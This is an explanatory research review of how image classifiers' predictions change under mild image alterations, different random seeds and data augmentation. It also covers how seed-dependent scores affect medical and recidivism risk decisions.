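ImageNet-P has no contrast sequences. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-C, includes contrast and brightness changes at five levels of severity, but it measures errors rather than flips. Based on Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% on ordinary photographs, about 32% with altered brightness and about 61% with altered contrast, averaged over the five levels. As with churn, the share of predicted labels that changed is at least the difference between the error rates, so altering contrast must have changed at least about 37% of ResNet-50's predicted labels, and altering brightness at least about 8%.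 The contrast and brightness changes aren't matched in severity, so these figures don't show that networks are inherently more sensitive to contrast.

The benchmarks also show that the effect of normalisation is hard to predict. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that batch normalisation made one network, VGG-19, less stable under small perturbations, which is true by their measure of changes in the five most probable classes. By flip probability, however, the version with batch normalisation was slightly more stable, both under brightness changes and on average. It also made fewer errors when the contrast changed.

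### Mild changes to four kinds of image

Kalita and Singh (October 2026) tested seven networks on each of four datasets, for a total of 28 configurations. Four networks were convolutional and three were vision transformers. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs of similar objects), a set of scene photographs, and OCTMNIST (retinal scans).

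Each run used 1,000 test images and six mildly altered copies of each. The table shows how often the convolutional networks' predicted labels changed. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, measured after enlarging the images for the network.

| Alteration | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Flips, CIFAR-10 | Flips, STL-10 | Flips, scenes | Flips, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
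| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 15.2 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Slight random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as the brightness change did but flipped nearly eight times as many labels. This is probably because brightening an image leaves its pattern intact, while compression distorts fine detail. The researchers compressed each image at its original size, and a CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide, so it has little detail to lose. JPEG compression flipped fewer labels on the larger photographs. On the retinal scans, which are even smaller than CIFAR-10 images, it barely changed the pixels and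 flipped few labels.

The brightness test multiplied pixel values by 1.1 instead of adding a constant. Apart from clipping, this equals raising the contrast by 10% and then adding a tenth of the image's mean brightness. On CIFAR-10 it changed pixel values two and a half times as much as the contrast change alone, but it flipped almost the same share of predicted labels. The added constant therefore seems to have had little effect on these networks, much as adding a constant to every input has no effect on a linear classifier whose weights sum to zero.

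A flipped prediction counts as instability only if the image's correct label stays the same. To check that it did, Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model classify 360 altered images from the three photographic datasets, and it assigned all of them to their original class. They did not use human raters or check the retinal scans.

Transformers changed their labels less often than convolutional networks, but they were also more accurate on the photographs. These are averages over each group of networks and all six alterations:

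| Dataset | Convolutional: accuracy | Flips | Transformers: accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 8.7% | 94% | 4.7% |
| STL-10 | 95% | 2.4% | 98% | 0.9% |
| Scenes | 92% | 2.5% | 93% | 2.1% |
| Retinal scans | 63% | 7.7% | 61% | 6.9% |

The two groups were about equally stable where they were about equally accurate, so much of the transformers' advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from better pretrained features rather than the transformer design.

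Flip rates can be much higher when a model has to reason about an image. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026) tests two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

On questions that need several steps of reasoning, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* reports that changing the exposure produced about 43 flipped answers per 100 unaltered items with Qwen and 62 with Gemma. On questions about robots at work, the figures were 19 and 26. On medical images, the researchers changed the window level, a setting similar to brightness that determines which scan values appear as mid-grey. That produced 58 flips per 100 items with Qwen and 51 with Gemma. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the image classifiers, because the questions and alterations differ.

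### Does a consistency check add anything to confidence?

Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction could make altered copies of the image and see whether the label survives. Kalita and Singh turn this into a consistency score for each image:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

Here $S$ is the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and $D$ is the average absolute change in confidence. If five of six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is about 0.87. The score can miss changes, because a switch from "cat" at 60% to "dog" at 60% counts as no change in confidence.

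The consistency score was tested by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen correct prediction than for a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score reached 0.819, while the network's confidence in its original prediction reached 0.876. For the transformers, the figures were 0.855 and 0.891. The consistency score was therefore less informative than the network's confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of copies that kept the label separated right from wrong no better than guessing.

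An inequality like the one that limits churn helps to explain this. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest raw scores for the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the raw scores after an alteration. The label can flip only if the top score's fall and a rival's rise together close the gap, which requires

$$\gamma \leq |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

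where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. If the gap is 3, for example, a fall of 1.5 in the top score and a rise of 1.5 in its rival are just enough to produce a tie.

Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the original gap and on how far the scores move. The gap is known without altering the image, so a consistency check can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. On ordinary images, the scores moved hardly any further for wrong predictions. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones at 0.515, which is close to guessing.

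The same inequality can be used to identify stable predictions with little computation. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images per run, Kalita and Singh calculated the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ across the six alterations, then set a threshold above about 95% of these values. They certified any new image whose gap exceeded the threshold. If the new images come from the same source, at most 5% of them can be both certified and flipped by one of the alterations. In the worst run, 0.3% were. The method certified 23% of images overall, but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images with the convolutional networks.

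Consistency was more useful when something had made the network overconfident. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score separated right from wrong predictions better than the gap did, by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. The score also detected many adversarial examples, which often receive very high confidence. But when the researchers combined consistency with confidence, the benefit under noise almost disappeared unless they had labelled examples with similar noise to fit the combination.

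A stable prediction can still be wrong, and the retinal scans are an extreme case. The networks kept the same label in more than 90% of trials but classified only 57% to 66% of scans correctly. Accuracy was low partly because some conditions were rare in the training data but as common as the others in the test data. Drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans, and one network correctly identified only 12% of the drusen test scans. Its wrong answers for those scans were as stable as its other answers.

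### Equally accurate models can respond differently

These tests measure how one network responds to an altered image. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked whether networks that differ only in their seed respond the same way. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Such models may behave differently on other data, and their ordinary test results give no reason to prefer one.

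Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For instance, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. The standard equations predict that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. Both versions fit the early data, so an arbitrary choice, such as the starting values of the fitting procedure, determines the forecast.

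D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data. In an earlier study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so we would expect every accurate copy of the network to use them and to fail when they are missing. With underspecification, only some of the copies fail.

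To look for this pattern, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and how they initialized the new layer's weights. They tested all the networks on the most severe alterations in ImageNet-C. The table shows average accuracy and its standard deviation across runs.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
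|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |

When the contrast changed, accuracy varied about seven times as much between ResNet-50 runs as on ordinary photographs, and about 20 times as much between BiT runs. Chance can't explain this much variation, so some runs really were more accurate than others on images with altered contrast. The textbook formula overestimates chance variation, and with 50,000 test images it still gives a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for BiT. Accuracy varied much less when the brightness changed, and for BiT that variation could be due to chance.

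D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on altered ones. Copies that did well on one alteration weren't reliably better on another either. Jordan's later ImageNet runs also varied more in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than on familiar ones.

Runs also disagreed more often on individual predictions for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. Both networks also made many more errors on ObjectNet, which leaves more room for disagreement.

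A smaller experiment from August 2026 suggests that contrast and brightness still drive copies apart. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, trained five copies of a network on satellite images with different seeds. The network was a spiking transformer, whose internal units send on-or-off pulses instead of continuous values. They measured disagreement by mutual information:

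$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} H(p_j)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and larger when it spreads it over several. $p_j$ is the list of probabilities from copy $j$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the five lists. If all the copies give the same probabilities, $I$ is zero.

| | Confidence of the averaged prediction | Mutual information |
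|---|---|---|
| Original images | 97.4% | 0.02 |
| Contrast doubled | 78.5% | 0.21 |
| Brightened | 76.9% | 0.24 |
| Darkened | 83.9% | 0.17 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 96.5% | 0.03 |

Doubling the contrast increased disagreement between the copies about ninefold, while rotating the images by 90 degrees had little effect, perhaps because satellite images have no natural "up". But disagreement made up only about a third of the total entropy, both before and after the contrast change. Each copy also became less certain, so the copies did not simply become confident in different answers. The experiment measures differences in probabilities rather than in accuracy, so it isn't a repeat of the ImageNet test.

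### From cameras to hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models for practical use. They used ten different seeds to fine-tune a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between seeds on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the models were almost equally well calibrated for each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly for the new one.

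The seed also changed what language models relied on. All 100 models trained to rate the similarity of two sentences did about equally well on the ordinary test, but some associated jobs with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Their most detailed example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The model processes a hospital patient's record in six-hour blocks and estimates the risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The records came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and covered about 700,000 patients.

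Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood creatinine levels. Most patients have this test routinely in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may also have it later in the day. In the test data, kidney injury was therefore more common when creatinine was measured in the afternoon or evening (about 9%) than at night or in the morning (about 5% to 6%). A model can use the time of the test to predict kidney injury, but that time reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health, so relying on it could cause errors in a hospital with a different routine.

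D'Amour and colleagues moved the recorded times to another part of the day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. They then compared two recurrent networks (models that process a record step by step) that differed only in their seed. The table shows how many decisions changed when they moved records made between midnight and 6 a.m. to the afternoon. Each record is one six-hour block, so a patient can appear more than once.

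| Change in decision | First model | Second model | Same records in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "at risk" to "not at risk" | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| From "not at risk" to "at risk" | 394 | 764 | 103 |

Altering the input changed 1,794 of the first model's decisions and 1,970 of the second's, but only 526 changes were common to both. The second model was almost twice as likely to raise a new alarm. For most of the affected records, the seed therefore determined whether the altered input changed the decision.

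Each model changed its decision on only about 0.5% of the roughly 333,000 night-time test records with a creatinine test. The two models mostly changed decisions on different records, but their responses were related, because they had more changes in common than the roughly ten expected if they had changed decisions independently. Some of the difference between the models may have existed before the alteration, because two seeds can place different patients close to the decision threshold.

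The models could perform well without the recorded time. D'Amour and colleagues trained a similar network without it, and that network scored 36.8 on their main measure of performance, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 models that had used it. However, the new network's internal features still contained information about the time of day, which could be predicted from them with 85% accuracy.

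## Does training with data augmentation make predictions more stable?

Data augmentation probably makes a network's predictions vary less between training runs, although the most direct evidence is a single experiment on small photographs. Augmentation also makes a network less sensitive to the alterations used in training, but does little to reduce its sensitivity to others. Strong augmentation can raise average accuracy while making a network consistently worse at recognising some classes.

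Training with random crops adds another source of randomness, though this adds little churn in long runs. It also changes the examples the network fits, so the network learns a different function, which may respond less to cropping. Because these changes happen together, a fall in churn doesn't prove that the network has learned to ignore cropping.

### Comparing runs with equal accuracy

Augmentation usually raises accuracy, which by itself leaves less room for two runs to disagree. To control for accuracy, Jordan compared two ways of making CIFAR-10 training worse. One removed the augmentation (random mirroring, small shifts and blanked-out squares), and the other kept it but removed a fixed 80% of the training photographs. Each lowered average accuracy from about 94.4% to about 87.5%.

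| | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs, no augmentation | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| One-fifth of the photographs, with augmentation | 87.5% | 89.8% |

Without augmentation, accuracy had 3.5 times as much variance between runs, or nearly twice the standard deviation. Combining the networks into an ensemble added 3.7 points without augmentation and 2.3 points with it. An ensemble can correct one network's mistake only if enough of the others get that image right, so the larger gain suggests that the networks trained without augmentation shared fewer mistakes and disagreed with each other more often.

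These figures give only a lower bound on churn, since two models must disagree on at least as large a share of images as the difference in their accuracy. A typical network must have disagreed with its ensemble on at least 3.7% of images when trained without augmentation and 2.3% when trained on less data, but the true rates could be much higher. Some of the extra variance could also come from some runs being truly better than others.

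The reduced dataset may also explain part of the contrast. All the networks in that group were trained without the same 40,000 photographs, so they probably shared mistakes about the kinds of image that were missing. Jordan concludes that augmentation reduces variance but does not know how. The altered copies may rule out some of the functions that would otherwise fit the training data equally well.

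In ordinary use, augmentation may also reduce churn by raising accuracy. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, observed such a link when they varied network size rather than augmentation. They trained 50 copies each of a smaller and a larger network on five medical image datasets, varying only the starting weights of the final layer. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy changed by less than a point and the share with full agreement by at most 0.6 points.

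### Does stability carry over to other alterations?

Training a network on data altered in a particular way makes it less sensitive to that alteration. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) reports this for all but the first one or two layers of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) tested whether the benefit extends to other alterations.

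They pasted cut-out objects onto photographs of nature scenes, which let them alter an object while keeping everything else the same. Their 18 alterations included shifts, rotations, blur, brightness and contrast. They trained a separate network with each one, then measured its sensitivity to all 18:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x_1) - g(x_2)\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert}$$

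Here $g$ gives the network's internal features just before its output layer. The images $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only in how the object is altered, while $x$ and $x'$ are two random images. A sensitivity of 0 means the alteration has no effect on the features, and 1 means it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated image.

| Test images | Trained with the tested alteration | Trained with a different one | Trained with none |
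|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Networks trained with one alteration were about as sensitive to a different one as networks trained with none. Three other network designs, including a vision transformer, gave the same result on the training objects. Training a network with random shifts therefore probably won't make it less sensitive to changes in contrast. But these results are averages over many pairs of alterations, so they could hide some benefit between closely related ones, such as blurring and pixelation.

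Training with the tested alteration cut sensitivity by nearly two-thirds on new objects, but by only about a sixth on CIFAR-10, which contains a different kind of image. This fits Azulay and Weiss's earlier finding that networks trained on random crops remained unstable on unfamiliar photographs.

In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues trained networks with between one and eight kinds of alteration, then used the networks' features to classify new objects. Accuracy was close to 100% when training had included every alteration in the test, even if it also included others. It fell quickly when any were missing.

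Learning to ignore something can also make a network worse at tasks that depend on it. The researchers pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to recognise the original classes, for which the pasted objects were irrelevant. They then froze the network's features and trained a new output layer to identify which of ten objects had been pasted. The network was right only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for one that had trained on the photographs without pasted objects.

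### A stable average of unstable networks

Augmentation may make the average prediction of many networks stable under an alteration without making each network stable, even when the augmentation covers exactly that alteration. Gerken and Kessel prove this in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) for extremely wide networks and an ensemble that averages over all possible starting weights. They assume training includes every version of every image, such as all four 90-degree rotations.

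In this setting, the ensemble's prediction for an image $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training example $i$ and $w_i(x)$ is its weight. Rotating $x$ merely reassigns the weights among the rotated copies of each training image. Those copies all have the same label, so the sum stays the same.

The result holds for any image at any point in training, even before training starts. The difference between a single network's output and the average depends on that network's starting weights and can change when the image is rotated, so a stable ensemble is not evidence that its members are stable.

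*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of ordinary width trained with random augmentation, if the architecture and the distribution of starting weights have suitable symmetry. A real ensemble has a limited number of members, so it only approximates the ideal average. The proofs also require changes that can be undone, such as rotations and mirror images, so they don't cover ordinary cropping, which discards part of the picture.

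### How cropping can harm particular classes

The standard cropping method for ImageNet keeps a random share of each photograph's area, usually between 8% and 100%, and resizes the result. With those limits, about a quarter of crops keep less than 30% of the photograph.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) varied the minimum crop size from 100% of the image (no cropping) to 8%, and trained ResNet-50 20 times at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy across classes, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Because these figures are averages over 20 runs, an unlucky seed is an implausible explanation for the drops.

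These are extreme cases among 1,000 classes. For 2.6% of classes, Balestriero and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy, at 99% confidence. If cropping had no effect on any class, chance would produce about 1%. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so this test gives little evidence of harm in those designs.

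The harm can persist when engineers reuse a network for another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained new output layers to recognise 10,000 species and other natural categories from iNaturalist. For one category, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the original training had included strong cropping.

Cropping causes this kind of harm when it makes an image fit a neighbouring label. In an example from *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), a small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel. The label is still "car", so the network learns to call such pictures cars and then mislabels photographs whose correct label is "wheel".

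However, much of the measured harm comes from ImageNet's labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues rescored ResNet-50 with human-checked labels that allow more than one correct answer. For the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on barn spiders had fallen from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with the corrected labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

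Even with corrected labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points. About 53% of the confusions in the worst-affected classes were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, and 16% involved classes with nearly the same meaning. The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects that look alike in some details, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

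### Why sparing the harmed classes doesn't help

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell as they cropped the other classes more strongly. They suggest that augmenting most of the data biases the whole network.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain that leaving wheel photographs whole doesn't remove the crops of cars that look like wheels. They therefore reduced cropping for the classes that the network had started to predict too often, such as "car". The table compares their method with the alternatives, using the original labels.

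| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (8% lower limit) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild (60% lower limit) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong, but none for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but reduced for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Exempting the harmed classes from cropping made their accuracy almost 11 points lower than cropping every class did. Reducing the cropping of over-predicted classes recovered nearly half of the difference between strong and mild cropping and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. A similar change for a small vision transformer raised accuracy on its harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%, which suggests that transformers have this problem too.

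Other kinds of augmentation can have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the research to methods that combine training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a training method, tested on five datasets, that limits how much augmentation widens the accuracy gap between classes.

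Class-level losses persist after averaging over many runs, unlike the changes that a new seed causes. Augmentation could therefore make some predictions more stable by making them consistently wrong. Neither ImageNet study measured churn within the harmed classes, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Comparing augmentation policies image by image

Little research from 2025 or 2026 compares the labels that networks trained with different augmentation policies give to the same images. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but of internal features rather than labels. It records how networks trained with the same seed and different augmentation respond to 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

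The responses form a cloud of points, one per image. To compare two networks, He and colleagues centred and rescaled the clouds, rotated or reflected one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference, $\rho$. They then compared the effect of augmentation with the effect of the seed:

$$D_{\text{aug}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_p^{(i)}) + \rho(X_0^{(j)}, X_p^{(j)})\right]$$

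$$D_{\text{seed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_0^{(j)}) + \rho(X_p^{(i)}, X_p^{(j)})\right]$$

Here $X_0^{(i)}$ is the cloud for seed $i$ without augmentation, and $X_p^{(i)}$ is the cloud for the same seed with augmentation $p$. The augmentation added random noise to a square patch of each training image. Small patches with faint noise changed the features about as much as a new seed did, and larger patches with stronger noise changed them more. This pattern comes from only three seeds, though it appeared in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

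Different features can still produce the same label, so these distances don't measure churn. However, He and colleagues found that combining networks helped more when their augmentations had changed the features in more diverse directions. As in Jordan's experiment, a larger gain suggests that the networks shared fewer mistakes.

A direct test would need several seeds for each augmentation policy, because two networks trained with different policies would disagree somewhat even if the policy had no effect. It would also need to track individual images, because overall figures can hide changes in which images have full agreement. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to the larger network on X-rays, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points and the share of images with full agreement by 0.1 points, but 5.2% of the images had full agreement with one network size and not with the other.

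## When does it matter that a person's result depends on the seed?

The seed matters to a person when changing it could move their score across a cutoff used to make a decision, such as a treatment threshold or the last place on a list of patients to call. Most people's scores are far enough from the cutoff that retraining would not change the decision. For people close to it, researchers disagree about whether the dependence on the seed is a harmless by-product of training or means the decision lacks a proper reason.

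### Fifty copies of a chest X-ray model

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained the X-ray model CheXNet 50 times. The model estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a hernia. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same 78,468 training images, so only the order of the images differed.

They judged each run by its AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure in medicine. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows five of the findings, measured on 22,433 test images. The last column compares the highest and lowest scores the 50 runs gave the same X-ray, as percentiles of all the scores for that finding.

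| Finding | Average AUC | Width of the range holding 95% of runs | Average gap between an X-ray's highest and lowest percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.883 | 0.004 | 31 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.906 | 0.012 | 40 |
| Pneumonia | 0.760 | 0.023 | 45 |
| Nodule | 0.772 | 0.011 | 49 |
| Hernia | 0.911 | 0.067 | 49 |

The AUC for hernias varied most, probably because the test set contains only 42. Across all 14 findings, the average gap in the last column was 43 percentiles. One patient's pneumonia score ranged from the 48th percentile to the 95th, so the same X-ray looked ordinary in one run and ranked among the most suspicious 5% in another.

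AUC can stay the same through such changes because it measures only how often sick patients rank above healthy ones. Suppose patients A and B have pneumonia and C doesn't. If one run ranks them A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A, both runs have an AUC of 0.5, although A and B have swapped places.

The percentile gaps somewhat overstate the instability a patient would usually face. They compare the two most extreme of 50 runs, and two random runs would usually be closer. The average pneumonia score was also only 1.2%, so a small change in probability can move an X-ray past thousands of others. Zech and colleagues set no threshold for a diagnosis, so their results don't show how many diagnoses would change. The gaps would matter most in a hospital that used the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

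### A place on a short list

Hospitals use rankings this way when staff time is scarce. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, simulated a care manager who each month contacts the patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency hospital stay. They used the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients and trained each model ten times on the same data. One task covered all emergency stays, and three others covered stays for lung disease (COPD), diabetes and heart failure.

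The overlap between two lists is the number of patients on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 patients with 80 names in common contain 120 different people, so their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Lists from neural networks overlapped less than lists from logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) on every task and at every length. Shorter lists also overlapped less than longer ones, so the seed matters more when a hospital can help fewer people.

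Lopez-Martinez and colleagues plot the overlaps as curves, but they report numbers for how closely two runs agree on the order of all patients. They use Kendall's tau, which is the share of patient pairs that two runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Reason for hospital stay | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.965 | 0.931 |
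| COPD | 0.927 | 0.954 |
| Diabetes | 0.906 | 0.588 |
| Heart failure | 0.987 | 0.885 |

A tau of 0.588 means that two runs ranked about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders. The diabetes network had few admissions to learn from, since only 701 of about 5 million monthly records preceded a diabetes admission. For all emergency stays, about one pair in 30 was reversed. Most of these pairs involve low-risk patients whom nobody would call, so tau is a poor measure of stability at the top of the list.

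The seed also changed the make-up of the lists. With 30 places, the gender balance for all emergency stays varied by 10 percentage points across the ten runs, and so did the share of white patients. That is only three people, but a clinic that looked at one run would not know that the balance depended on the seed.

A ranking also makes each patient's result depend on everyone else's. If a new seed leaves one patient's score unchanged but raises the scores of patients ranked just below, the first patient can still drop in the ranking.

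### New seeds and new patients

Retraining on different patients would also change the risk estimates, so the seed's effect should be compared with that change. Miller and Blume made this comparison using simulated patients whose true risk they knew. They trained each kind of model 100 times, each on a new sample of patients, then 100 times on one fixed sample with only the seed varying. Each sample had either 500 or 5,000 patients, and every model made predictions for the same 10,000 test patients.

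All the models had an average accuracy between 72% and 74%. The table shows how much the estimates varied for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%. Each figure is the average width, in percentage points, of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's estimates.

| Model | 500 patients, new sample | 500 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, new sample | 5,000 patients, new seed only |
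|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with extra curved terms, exact solver | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

In Miller and Blume's two-layer network, the range of estimates across new seeds was 28% as wide as the range across new samples with 500 patients, and 60% as wide with 5,000. These figures only loosely support their conclusion that a new seed can change a neural network's estimates about as much as new training data can. But even a 9-point difference is large for a patient near a threshold.

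They also conclude that logistic regression is more stable than neural networks, but the table shows that this depends on how the logistic regression is trained. The exact solver finds the same best answer every time. Training on random batches stops near that answer, at a point that depends on the seed. With 5,000 patients, logistic regression trained on random batches varied more between seeds than either network did, even though it has only six adjustable numbers and the two-layer network has nearly 34,000.

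The starting weights can change whether someone gets treatment, but only if that person is a borderline case. Even a wide range of estimates doesn't change the decision unless it crosses the threshold. Among patients with a true risk of 50% to 60%, two seeds of the two-layer network led to different decisions 8.3% of the time with 500 training patients and 11.1% with 5,000. The rate rose although the estimates varied less, probably because more of them were close to the threshold. With 5,000 training patients, new seeds changed almost no decisions for patients whose true risk was below 40% or above 70%.

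The second test used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, to predict which patients would die within 30 days. About 7% did. The neural networks' estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly for high-risk patients, well above the 7% threshold for action. Much of this variation therefore didn't affect whether to act, but it would still matter if a doctor told the patient the estimate or used it to choose between treatments.

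Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar. This advice suits their simulation, in which a logistic model generated the outcomes and left little extra structure for a neural network to learn. But simpler models aren't always more stable. On the medical images that Lockfisch and colleagues studied, larger networks agreed more often where their extra capacity also made them more accurate.

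### Predicting who will reoffend

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release, and judges consider its results when deciding on parole. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternatives with similar accuracy. The alternatives were simple scoring rules that add up points for each risk factor, not neural networks, so the study shows how much good models can disagree about people but doesn't measure the effect of a network's seed.

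For 1,881 people released in 2019, two models chosen at random agreed 91% of the time (a churn of 9%). All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people (an ambiguity of about 30%). Most disagreements involved people near the boundary between the two predictions. The models weighted the same risk factors quite differently but usually made the same prediction.

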